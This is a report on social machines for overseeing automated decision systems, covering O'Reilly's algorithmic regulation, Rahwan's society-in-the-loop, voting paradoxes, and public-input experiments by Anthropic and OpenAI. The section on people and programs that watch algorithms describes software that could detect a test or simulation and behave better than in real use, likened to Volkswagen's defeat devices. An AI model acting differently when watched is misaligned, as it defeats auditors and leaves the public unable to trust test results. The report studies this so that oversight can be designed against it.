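# Social machines for algorithmic regulation: collective human oversight of automated decision systems

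## What a social machine is, and two meanings of algorithmic regulation

A social machine is a system in which people and software each perform set parts of a task that neither could do alone. In the astronomy project Galaxy Zoo, for example, volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape, while software distributes the photographs and combines the answers. Researchers, companies and public bodies have used the same kind of system to oversee automated decision systems, which are software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people or content, such as scoring job applicants or recommending videos. Volunteers or people affected by the decisions look for faults, a public body or a jury may judge what they find, and software does the testing and counting.

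In collective oversight, many people outside the team that runs a system monitor and correct it, usually with software. Conventional oversight is done by a public authority with legal powers to set or apply rules, inspect and penalise. Many arrangements combine the two. The practical questions are what a crowd can do that an authority cannot, and when the crowd still needs the authority.

### People as parts of a machine

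Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, gave the term "social machine" its modern sense in *Weaving the Web* (1999), a book he wrote with Mark Fischetti. He hoped that people would do the creative work on the Web while machines did the administration. William Allen, a Royal Navy captain, was already discussing the idea in 1846. Nigel Shadbolt and other computer scientists later distinguished a social machine from the platform it runs on. A platform such as Twitter serves whatever purposes its users have, so it can host thousands of social machines at once.

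*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) defines a machine as a set of parts, each with a definite function, that interact to perform a task. The parts need not be electric or mechanical. In a social machine, some of the parts are human beings ("participants"), and the whole does something that no single part could easily do. This definition covers any technical equipment, not only software, so social machines are much older than the Web.

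The moving assembly line is a social machine. Each station repeats a single operation on the product as it passes. Machines do some of the operations, and people do the ones that are hard to automate. It doesn't matter which worker stands at which station, and workers can do their jobs without knowing what the line as a whole produces. A bureaucracy such as a post office or a bank works similarly, with routine tasks, standard forms going in and out, and a hierarchy in which an individual clerk has little say over the whole. The online marketplace eBay looks different because nobody there is told what to do. Buyers bid because they want the goods, and their bids set the price. Buyers and sellers then rate each other, and these ratings form their reputations. A top-rated seller can get about 3% more for the same item.

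Cristianini and Scantamburlo build on this difference between the clerk and the bidder. In one kind of social machine, participants carry out tasks that someone else chose, in return for a reward. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, tag faces in photographs or type out handwritten words, often without knowing what larger system uses their answers. In the other kind, participants pursue their own goals under rules designed so that their actions together perform the machine's task. The ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, showed two strangers the same image and rewarded them for typing the same word. The players wanted to win, and their matching words provided an accurate label for the image. Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month. YouTube's viewers do comparable work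 for its recommendation software without needing to know it.

Building the second kind is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired outcome. If the designer succeeds, the machine can pursue a goal, such as higher sales, that none of its participants share. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call this an autonomous social machine, provided the participants cannot determine the behaviour of the whole. They class Wikipedia as a possible hybrid, since its editors keep debating and revising the rules they work under.

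That condition is a defect for oversight because people who cannot alter the machine supply evidence through their reports, but somebody else decides what to do with it.

### O'Reilly's proposal

The other half of the subject goes back to Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and investor. O'Reilly (2013), in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, used the word "regulation" much as an engineer would. A car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air, an autopilot regulates the course of a plane, and card companies regulate charges to catch fraud. He found four features that such systems share and urged governments to copy them:

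1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
2. measurement, in real time, of whether that outcome is coming about;
3. algorithms, by which he meant sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data arrive;
4. a periodic and deeper check on whether the algorithms themselves are correct and perform as expected.

In a later book, O'Reilly asked for a "clear" understanding of the outcome instead of a deep one. This is a weaker requirement, because a city can state a traffic target clearly while understanding very little about traffic.

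O'Reilly's best example from government was the central bank, which has clear goals, uses public data to measure whether it is meeting them, and changes the money supply when it isn't. He complained that most regulators attend to rules and lose sight of results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had models that flagged hedge funds whose returns beat those of similar funds by a suspicious margin, but each flag then led to a long investigation and negotiation. By contrast, when Google discovers a new kind of spam, it changes its rules for everyone at once. O'Reilly wanted laws to set goals, rights and limits, and the detailed regulations beneath them to change as often as a programmer's code.

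He also thought that ratings could take over much of the work of regulation. Ride-hailing services ask every passenger to rate the driver, and they drop drivers who are rated badly. O'Reilly held that reputation protects customers better "than any amount of government regulation". He gave no measurements for this, although the chapter asks for measurement almost everywhere else. He acknowledged that algorithmic regulation gives regulators more power and that officials find new uses for data they gathered for another purpose. A system that tracks speed also tracks location. Operators often keep their methods secret so that nobody can game the system, which makes the methods hard to check. He proposed strictly limiting re-use and letting outsiders audit the data and, where possible, inspect it freely.

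### The loop, step by step

Engineers call such an arrangement a feedback loop, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo restate O'Reilly's proposal in terms of control theory. A controller needs a sensor to measure the current state of the system it controls, a target state to compare with that measurement, and a way to act on the difference. After the controller acts, the sensor measures the state again.

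O'Reilly foresaw road tolls that vary with traffic. In a hypothetical example, a city wants 1,000 cars an hour in its centre and currently charges a £5 toll.

- **Sensor.** Cameras count 1,400 cars in an hour.
- **Target.** The city has set 1,000.
- **Comparison.** The software subtracts and finds 400 cars too many.
- **Adjustment.** Its rule adds 50p for every 100 cars over the target, so the toll rises by £2, to £7.

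Suppose each extra pound keeps 100 cars away. In the next hour the cameras count 1,200 cars, and the toll goes up to £8. An hour later they count 1,100. The gap halves each time, so the system settles towards 1,000 cars and a toll of £9. A much harsher rule would overshoot instead of getting there faster. If the software added £2.50 for every 100 cars over the target, the toll would jump to £15 and traffic would drop to 400 cars. The next correction would cut the toll to nothing and bring in 1,900 cars. Each swing away from the target would be half as large again as the one before.

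People have to do two jobs outside this loop. Somebody had to choose the number 1,000, and the software cannot assess whether it was a good choice. Somebody also has to notice if the toll starts swinging between nothing and £15, and rewrite the rule. This second job is O'Reilly's fourth requirement.

### Regulation by algorithms and regulation of algorithms

Cristianini and Scantamburlo list clear outcomes, measurement and adjustment as the central elements of O'Reilly's scheme. They leave out his fourth requirement, understandably, since a loop will run without it. But that requirement gives the term "algorithmic regulation" its second meaning.

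In the first meaning, algorithms regulate people, as the toll and a driver's star rating do. The legal scholar Karen Yeung defined this sense in 2017 as sustained and intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. In the second meaning, people regulate algorithms with the help of software. The subtitle of Ulbricht and Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* (2021) covers both meanings and includes the phrase "regulation of and through algorithms". They wrote that policy circles in 2016 had largely trusted the technology industry to regulate itself, but that by 2021 a consensus was forming that risky systems need independent, external oversight.

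O'Reilly's chapter includes a small example of the second meaning. Google gives searches to tens of thousands of people, asks whether they found what they were looking for, and adjusts its algorithms if enough of them answer no. This is a social machine that regulates an algorithm. Google owns this machine, picks the searches, and decides how many negative answers are enough to prompt a change.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo wrote about the first meaning, largely as a warning. They asked what would follow if a government used a feedback loop to regulate a whole society, giving each citizen a score with rewards and penalties attached. The closest example they found was a local experiment in the Chinese county of Suining. Citizens there began with 1,000 points and lost 50 for a drunk-driving conviction, 35 for having a child without permission and 30 to 50 for failing to repay a loan. The total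 placed each person in a class from A to D, which affected access to jobs, loans and welfare. State media criticised the scheme and the county dropped the classes. When they wrote, China's national system used blacklists without scores, and they said it was not an autonomous social machine.

This report is about the second meaning, which also covers Iyad Rahwan's later proposal to put society "in the loop". The warnings about the first meaning still matter, because a social machine used for oversight has its own sensors, targets and designers.

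### Which of the warnings carry over

One concerns proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome that matters. People can meet the proxy while missing the outcome. If some drivers in the toll example find a side street without cameras, the software can count exactly 1,000 cars and record the target as met while 1,200 are in the centre. Cristianini and Scantamburlo's main case is university rankings, which began as a way to make institutions accountable to the public, but prestige became the goal. They draw on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found universities hiring "ranking managers" and bending internal rules to climb the table. A proxy can also start out sound and become less reliable as the people it measures change their behaviour. Publication counts, for example, led many academics to put quantity before quality.

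Likewise, no overseer can measure the fairness of a hiring program directly. The overseer has to use a proxy, such as each group's pass rate, the number of complaints, or the number of errors in a sample. The program's owner can then improve that number without making the program fairer.

Sociologists use the term "reactivity" for people changing their conduct in response to a measure. The first meaning of algorithmic regulation, in which algorithms regulate people, relies on reactivity. A score influences people because they care about it, but it also changes their conduct in unplanned ways. Some Uber drivers, for example, put up with abusive passengers because an angry passenger can leave a bad review, and the company may "deactivate" a driver whose rating drops below 4.6 stars out of five. When people regulate algorithms, the company or agency that owns the software reacts. Its reaction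 is useful only if it repairs the system rather than just preparing it for the test.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo saw a dilemma over whether to keep the scoring formula secret. People game the formula if the operator publishes it, but they cannot work out how best to act if it is hidden. The dilemma is painful for citizens who are scored but milder for overseers of software. A company that knows the standard has no more reason to complain about not seeing the test cases in advance than a student has about not seeing the exam questions.

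Their argument about autonomy only partly applies to volunteers who check algorithms. They describe a "gravitational pull" in which people lose more by staying out as a scoring system grows, until joining is voluntary in name only. People who join may come to judge themselves and others by the score. Volunteers are much freer and can normally stop without losing a loan or a seat on a train, and the more likely problem is that too many of them stop.

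But another part of the argument applies fully. Any such machine needs an intermediary to gather the information and do the calculation, and whoever sets the rules of that calculation can steer everyone else. Participants may then have only "the illusion of freedom". In an oversight machine, somebody chooses which reports count, how the software combines them and how many it takes to trigger action. A platform that makes those choices alone can keep most of its control even if a million people take part.

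### Who detects, judges, sets the standard and compels

Oversight of any automated decision system requires four functions, which correspond to the parts of the loop: detecting possible faults, as the sensor does; judging whether they are faults, which is the comparison; setting the standard; and compelling change. In the toll example, the city set the standard and a single program did the rest. In the oversight of a welfare or hiring system, four different bodies may perform these functions, or nobody may perform one of them. Many people can therefore detect a fault without having the power to get it repaired.

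*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of detecting problems. In "police patrols", an authority inspects on its own initiative, and in "fire alarms", it acts when affected people complain. The paper argues that many observers in the early 1980s thought the US Congress was neglecting the agencies it had created because they were looking for patrols and missing the alarms. According to Magazinnik's 2020 lecture notes, *The Bureaucracy*, patrolling means reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings, all of which cost money. An alarm system gives citizens and interest groups access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and makes it easier for them to act together. On this account, legislators prefer alarms because others bear the cost of watching and because answering a complaint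 earns a voter's gratitude.

Ten years of further work made the weakness of each plainer. Direct monitoring takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save, as Lupia and McCubbins (1994) pointed out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*. Relying on an informed third party saves that time but gives the third party a chance to mislead. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, explained that those who raise alarms are by definition people whom the decision affects, so their reports are not necessarily credible. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the listener still has reason to believe an informant who has given something up to speak, faces a penalty for lying, or is known to want the same thing as the listener. Bawn noted that organised groups meet these conditions better than scattered ones, since they have the expertise to understand a decision and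 a reputation to lose. She also observed that lawmakers can make access easier for the groups they wish to help. Some people's complaints are therefore more likely to be heard than others', partly by design.

A person who raises an alarm still depends on somebody else to answer it. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wanted public-interest groups to do more than raise alarms. They proposed tripartism, which makes these groups a full third party to regulation, beside the agency and the firm. They reached this idea through a puzzle about cooperation, which they explained with a pollution game from the political scientist John Scholz. The figures in the game show the sulphur removed each year and what the firm pays.

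| | Firm cooperates | Firm evades |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency is flexible** | 100 tons; 2 million dollars | 50 tons; 1 million dollars |
| **Agency enforces to the letter** | 125 tons; 4 million dollars | 75 tons; 3 million dollars |

Evading saves the firm a million dollars whatever the agency does, and being strict gains the agency 25 tons whatever the firm does. So each follows its own interest and they end up with 75 tons for 3 million dollars, when both would have done better with 100 tons for 2 million. They can avoid this if the same inspector and firm expect to meet repeatedly, because each can then cooperate until the other cheats, punish the cheating, and then forgive.

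A long and friendly acquaintance also makes bribery more likely, as well as capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it regulates. Agencies traditionally rotate their inspectors to prevent this, but they lose the cooperation too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the acquaintance and giving a public-interest group three rights: to see all the information the regulator sees, to join negotiations between the agency and the firm, and to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. The group could then punish a firm that cheats and a regulator that allows it.

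Ayres and Braithwaite's plainest example is workplace safety. Elected union representatives accompany the inspector, question both sides at the closing meeting, receive the report, and can bring a case themselves if the inspector wrongly declines to. Workers therefore share in three of the four functions, namely detecting, judging and compelling. The legislature still sets the standard, because Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simple form of their scheme for carrying out rules that others have already settled.

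The third party may itself be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on competition to guard against this, rather than on further layers of guardians. Rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, are ready to expose a captured representative and take the seat. *Self-Interest and Responsive Regulation*, a critical review, argues that this is too trusting because they underrate the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups", and that their scheme is therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

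Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no base of power or information, and they wanted the state to pay for technical advisers as well as grant rights. Workers in a unionised factory have such a base because they know each other, can see the dangerous machine, and have an organisation with officers and funds. But people whom an algorithm has turned down for a job or a benefit are mostly strangers to one another, and many do not know that software was involved in the decision.

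## Society-in-the-loop: Rahwan's proposal for public control of algorithms

The union representatives in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme could hold an employer to account because the law already defined a safe workplace. For many automated decision systems, nobody has settled the equivalent question. With driverless cars, for example, someone must decide how much extra risk the cars may impose on pedestrians to make their passengers safer. Rahwan (2017) argued in *Society-in-the-Loop* that the public should settle such questions and then check that the software complies. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first proposed the idea in a 2016 blog post, and a journal published the paper in 2018.

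### From one supervisor to a whole society

Rahwan started from the human in the loop, an individual who reviews, corrects or approves a system's outputs. For decades, engineers have studied people in this role, such as pilots monitoring an autopilot. The role can be as small as marking an email as spam, which helps correct a filter.

The human in the loop regulates an algorithm by catching errors and answering for harm. For example, if a lender's program rejects an adult as too young because somebody mistyped her age, a clerk who sees her photograph can correct the mistake. Nobody has found a way to punish software, so Rahwan wanted a person to bear the consequences of mistakes and therefore have a reason to prevent them. He largely assumed such people could do this, although later research found that individual reviewers often miss errors.

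Rahwan was more concerned with a limit that would remain even if every reviewer were excellent. Competent supervision is enough when goals are what he called "uncontested" and "common". The clerk can correct the age because the applicant, the lender and the regulator all want it to be correct, and pilots and passengers agree that the plane should land safely. But the clerk cannot determine from the file whether the program should approve equal shares of men and women, or equal shares of the men and women who would repay. These two standards usually conflict if the groups repay at different rates.

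Rahwan thought this problem arises whenever a system has broad effects, as when software steers millions of cars, filters the news for millions of voters or allocates work across an economy. Society then has to agree on which values give way when values such as privacy and security conflict, and on who receives the benefits and who bears the harms. The buyer of a driverless car chooses it and is protected by it, while pedestrians bear part of the risk without any say. Economists call a risk imposed on others in this way a negative externality. An engineer at the car company may measure that risk, but has no authority to accept it on the pedestrians' behalf.

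Rahwan summed up his answer as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop. The HITL term keeps the supervisor's work of monitoring and correcting the system. The other term comes from political philosophy, where social contract theorists hold that a government is legitimate because the people it governs consent to it in return for order and protection. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes gave the ruler enormous power on these terms. Later thinkers such as John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau required the ruler to carry out the general will of the people and to answer for violating their rights. In Rahwan's algorithmic version, the groups that a system affects agree on the rights it must respect and the trade-offs it may make, and then monitor whether it complies. He applied this to companies as well as governments, since an algorithm can govern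 part of people's lives whoever operates it.

The comparison with government also explains why Rahwan kept the supervisor when he added the contract. Citizens do not run ministries, but they express their expectations through elections, opinion polls, associations and the press, and they can replace the people in charge. Rahwan likened this loop to public feedback on legislation. Because it is slow, someone whom a program wrongly refuses a loan still needs a supervisor to correct the decision.

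### Stating values and negotiating trade-offs

Rahwan accepted O'Reilly's four requirements for algorithmic regulation, but he thought identifying the desired outcome was a hard political problem. He reviewed the existing tools for each part of the work, starting with those the public can use to state its values.

Rahwan saw a cultural divide. Lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting where a system may violate a right, but they cannot always express that right in a form engineers can build to, and engineers cannot always describe what their systems do in terms an ethicist can assess. Researchers can help by surveying people about specific choices. They can also infer values from social media posts written after an algorithm has gone wrong, which is cheaper but leaves out people who don't post.

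Rahwan added that values change along with technology, as smartphones changed what people expect to keep private, so survey answers can go out of date. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of research on aligning AI systems with human values, found that 53% of papers treated values as fixed. It also found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", although 90% treated values as measurable.

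Once people have stated their values, somebody has to trade them off. Societies already do this when they set speed limits. A limit of zero would end road deaths, but no country adopts it, and regulators look for an acceptable balance by trial and error. Rahwan expected this to be much harder for a driverless car, because its designers make far more choices than a road authority does and its software may shift the balance as it learns.

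He pointed to two methods. One was computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision. The other was a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben, who drew on John Rawls's idea of choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance". Under this proposal, the car should do what rational people would choose if they did not know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian. Leben argued that they would pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In an invented case, swerving gives the passenger a 40% chance of survival and the pedestrian 90%, while driving straight on gives the passenger 99% and the pedestrian 10%. The lowest chance of survival is 40% if the car swerves and 10% if it drives on, so it swerves. This method always gives an answer, but it relies on a philosopher's account of what people would choose instead of a public vote.

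### People and programs that watch algorithms

The remaining parts of the machine check compliance. Rahwan wanted inspectors to observe how an algorithm behaves rather than rely on reading its source code, just as people regulate each other by watching conduct, not by examining brains. The code of a machine-learning system reveals little because problems such as discrimination often come from how the code and the data interact. The same learning program can produce a fair scoring system from one set of records and an unfair one from another. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had tested the behavior of online advertising and showed that searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting that the person had an arrest record.

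Rahwan envisaged professional algorithm auditors who would do this testing against standards set in advance. An auditor might send sample job applications to a hiring program to see whether irrelevant details change the result, or run a car's software in simulated traffic to see whether it puts cyclists at risk to protect passengers.

However, a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with "defeat devices", which kept emissions low during official tests but not on the road. Rahwan thought that a driverless car's software might similarly detect a simulation, perhaps because it contained far more ethical dilemmas than any real journey, and then drive more considerately than usual. Since passing a test before going on sale would prove little, he concluded that auditors must keep monitoring systems in real use, which is too much work to do by hand.

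For this he turned to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who in 2016 had proposed oversight programs, software that would "monitor, audit, and hold operational AI programs accountable". Rahwan compared them to spam filters with a much wider scope. Such a program might measure the bias of a news feed in real time and raise an alarm when it passed a threshold. A modest precedent already existed in advertising, where independent auditors had used browser plug-ins to check what online platforms told advertisers and had found inaccuracies.

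An oversight program can detect a fault and, if it has a threshold, determine whether the fault is acceptable. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and people disagree about questions such as how biased a news feed may be. Somebody also needs the power to act on what the program finds.

### Three voters and no winner

Rahwan's plan depends on the public being able to reach a collective answer, but majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's preferences are consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It can arise with as few as three voters, such as three people choosing a rule for driverless cars in unavoidable accidents.

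| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Protect passengers | Fewest deaths | Protect pedestrians |
| **Ben** | Fewest deaths | Protect pedestrians | Protect passengers |
| **Chloe** | Protect pedestrians | Protect passengers | Fewest deaths |

Ana's reason is that she drives her children to school. Ben wants above all to save as many lives as possible, but he also thinks that passengers, unlike pedestrians, chose the risk. Chloe walks everywhere and most dislikes software that counts people before deciding whom to hit.

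By two votes to one, the group prefers protecting passengers to minimizing deaths (Ana and Chloe), minimizing deaths to protecting pedestrians (Ana and Ben), and protecting pedestrians to protecting passengers (Ben and Chloe). Whichever rule the three adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

If they vote in rounds, whoever sets the order decides the result. If the first vote is between "protect passengers" and "fewest deaths", "protect passengers" wins but then loses the final to "protect pedestrians". If the first vote is between "fewest deaths" and "protect pedestrians", "protect passengers" wins the final. If it is between "protect passengers" and "protect pedestrians", "fewest deaths" wins the final. A car company that set the order could therefore get any of the three rules and truthfully report that a majority had backed it.

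No voting method removes the difficulty entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, no way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four mild conditions at once. The method must produce a group ranking whatever rankings people hold. It must place one option above another if everybody does. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And it must not always copy one person's ranking. Majority voting meets the last three conditions but fails the first, as the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows.

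Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, applied this branch of theory to the control of AI. They treated an AI system as a social choice function, a rule that takes in people's preferences and returns an outcome. In their notation, a system *f* receives a request *X* along with the stated preferences *P* of *n* stakeholders, and produces *Y*:

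*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on university courses. The education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants to feature prominently. Social choice theorists judge a function by its axioms, the properties that it ought to have, and Bachmann and colleagues adapted several of these to AI:

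- **Anonymity:** the system treats all stakeholders alike. A system that ignores everybody passes.
- **Participation:** stating a preference never leaves a person worse off than staying silent. A system could fail by using what people reveal to serve its operator's aims.
- **Unanimity:** if everybody prefers one possible output to another, the system does not produce the other.
- **Majority:** the same applies if more than half prefer it.
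- **Pareto efficiency:** the system does not produce an output if another would suit somebody better and nobody worse.

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, whether a car passes depends on which axiom the overseer picks. The majority axiom rules out all three options, since a majority prefers something else to each one, so no car could pass. Unanimity and Pareto efficiency rule out none of them, so a car could follow any of the three rules and pass. In a real cycle, these tests don't help the overseer choose among the options.

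Numerical limits can avoid this problem, and Bachmann and colleagues suggested using medians to set them. Suppose three people want the permitted gap in error rates between two groups to be at most 2, 5 and 10 percentage points, and each prefers limits closer to their own. The median, 5, then beats every other number in a majority vote. It is also hard to manipulate. If the person who wants 2 asks for 0 instead, the average falls from about 5.7 to 5, but the median does not change. This method can set a hiring program's permitted error gap, but it cannot settle the choice between protecting passengers, protecting pedestrians and minimizing deaths, because that choice has no natural midpoint.

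Collective control is therefore possible, but somebody has to choose the voting rule, the options and the weight of each group. Bachmann and colleagues wanted the public to decide the weights as well, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That is sensible, but the council would also need a voting rule.

They also proposed a way to check whether consultation makes a difference. An evaluator runs the system on many requests, with and without stakeholders' input, and counts how often stakeholders prefer the version without it. The public could have a say at eight points, from whether to build the system to how it behaves in use. Their model does not count developers as stakeholders, because developers "ultimately decide" what the function looks like.

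### Asking the public about cars

Rahwan had already helped to run a huge consultation through the Moral Machine, a website he built with colleagues. It showed visitors a driverless car that could not avoid killing somebody and asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as sparing passengers or pedestrians, or the young or the old. By July 2017 the site had collected over 30 million decisions. The team's results, published in *Nature* in 2018, covered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most clearly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

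Visitors chose whether to take part, so the sample was not representative, even with 40 million answers. No one had to act on the results either. Rahwan said only that they could help regulators and car makers understand the psychological barriers to adopting the cars, which is closer to market research than to public control.

### Asking the public about chatbots

Companies that make language models have gone further and used public input to write rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already using constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (the constitution) and train a model to prefer answers that fit them. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public participation in technology, to have members of the public supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes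 the results.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers started the discussion with 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so.

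To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement backed by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

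*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair. In groups of 700 and 300 people, a statement that appeals to 95% of the first and 20% of the second has the support of nearly three-quarters of all participants, but it scores only 0.19 and fails. The scoring therefore protects a minority that votes together and is large enough for the software to find, but not a small minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group strongly object to a statement and everybody else agrees, it scores 0.90 and passes easily.

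In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that gives such people a veto in proportion to their numbers. A coalition can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer the same set of other options to it, provided that this set's share of the options exceeds one minus the coalition's share of the voters. With 275 statements, 5% of the participants could strike out the 13 they liked least, even if everyone else wanted to keep them, provided that the 5% ranked the statements alike and disapproved of all 13. The rule requires people to rank the options instead of just clicking "agree", and somebody else must still decide which of the surviving options to use.

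Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The two models scored almost the same in general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. On political questions, however, the public model matched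 the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers thought this was because it declined to give an opinion more often.

These results do not show that the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers had no direct measure of that. *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

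A bigger gap is that the process did not settle trade-offs between principles. Two of the researchers' opening statements were that the AI should protect free speech even when content is offensive, and that it should not say racist or sexist things. People can easily agree with both, but the two can conflict. Huang and colleagues put each principle into the constitution independently and left the model to resolve any conflicts, whereas Rahwan wanted a social contract in order to settle them. The two models were experimental, and the effect on Anthropic's products was small. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

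OpenAI tried a different design in *Collective alignment* (2025). Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of a set of requests on which reasonable people might disagree, and gave their reasons. They did not have to read the Spec. A model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that this model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's training rather than the text of the Spec.

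Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which the company then reviewed internally. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, OpenAI adopted a change clarifying that models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of topic, party or candidate. That wording is in the October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025).

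OpenAI did not adopt two other ideas that had considerable support. According to LLMBase's news report *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular people, but the company refused because of the risk of mass targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for adults until it had done more research and product work. Both decisions may well have been right, but in both the company overruled the public, whereas the change it adopted clarified a rule it already had.

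Changing the Model Spec does not guarantee a change in the model, either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind it. Anyone at OpenAI may propose an amendment, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several things that prompt amendments.

### Lippmann's objection

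The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that the public should not decide such things. He wrote that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Nobody can be well informed on every policy question, and even an expert in medicine is a layperson on interest rates. Lippmann wanted the public only to check the use of state power, after hearing experts and journalists disagree in terms that ordinary people could follow.

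Rahwan saw a lot of merit in this but thought Lippmann had missed the public's second role, which is to shape moral values and norms. Experts can influence these by supplying facts, for instance about the benefits of exercise or recycling, but they cannot dictate them. Society should measure the performance of both experts and algorithms against these values.

His reply works best when facts and values can be separated cleanly, and in OpenAI's survey they could not. Participants judged each answer separately, so somebody who liked a tailored political message had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent out ten million of them. OpenAI gave this as a reason for more deliberation and expert advice before making bigger changes, which is roughly Lippmann's position. But the survey was at least partly at fault, because it asked for quick individual reactions. A group that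 had spent a weekend hearing evidence about political targeting might have answered differently. Huang and colleagues also thought their participants should have seen examples of the model's behaviour and been able to discuss the statements with one another. Lippmann's objection is strong against polling people who know little about a subject, but weaker if they are informed first.

### Who can make the operator comply

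Rahwan called for government regulation and industry standards that represent the public's expectations, "with corresponding oversight". He did not say which body would turn millions of survey answers into a rule, who would pay the auditors or give them access, or what would happen if an oversight program reported a problem or a company refused to comply.

The comparison with government is weakest on enforcement. Citizens can vote out a government that breaks its promises, but pedestrians have no such power over the directors of a car company. In Rahwan's account of Hobbes, strangers can rely on a contract because a third party will enforce it, but Rahwan's algorithmic contract names no such party. In each of the two chatbot experiments, the company concerned helped choose the questions, decided which answers to use and trained the model. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal would have let a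 public-interest group sue if the company ignored the result, but the participants in these experiments had no right to do so.

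## Institutional review instead of a single human overseer

Rahwan added public control to the human in the loop, but he still counted on that person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Many governments likewise let an agency use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as an official oversees it, usually without public control. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that officials often cannot do this job, so the requirement makes flawed systems look safe and leaves front-line staff to take the blame when those systems fail. He wanted agencies to show that both the algorithm and its oversight work before they use the algorithm, and he wanted the public to be able to refuse it.

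### What the policies ask of an overseer

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He found three approaches:

- **No decisions by software alone (20 documents).** The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards.
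- **Human discretion (14 documents).** Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses software in a case with a high impact.
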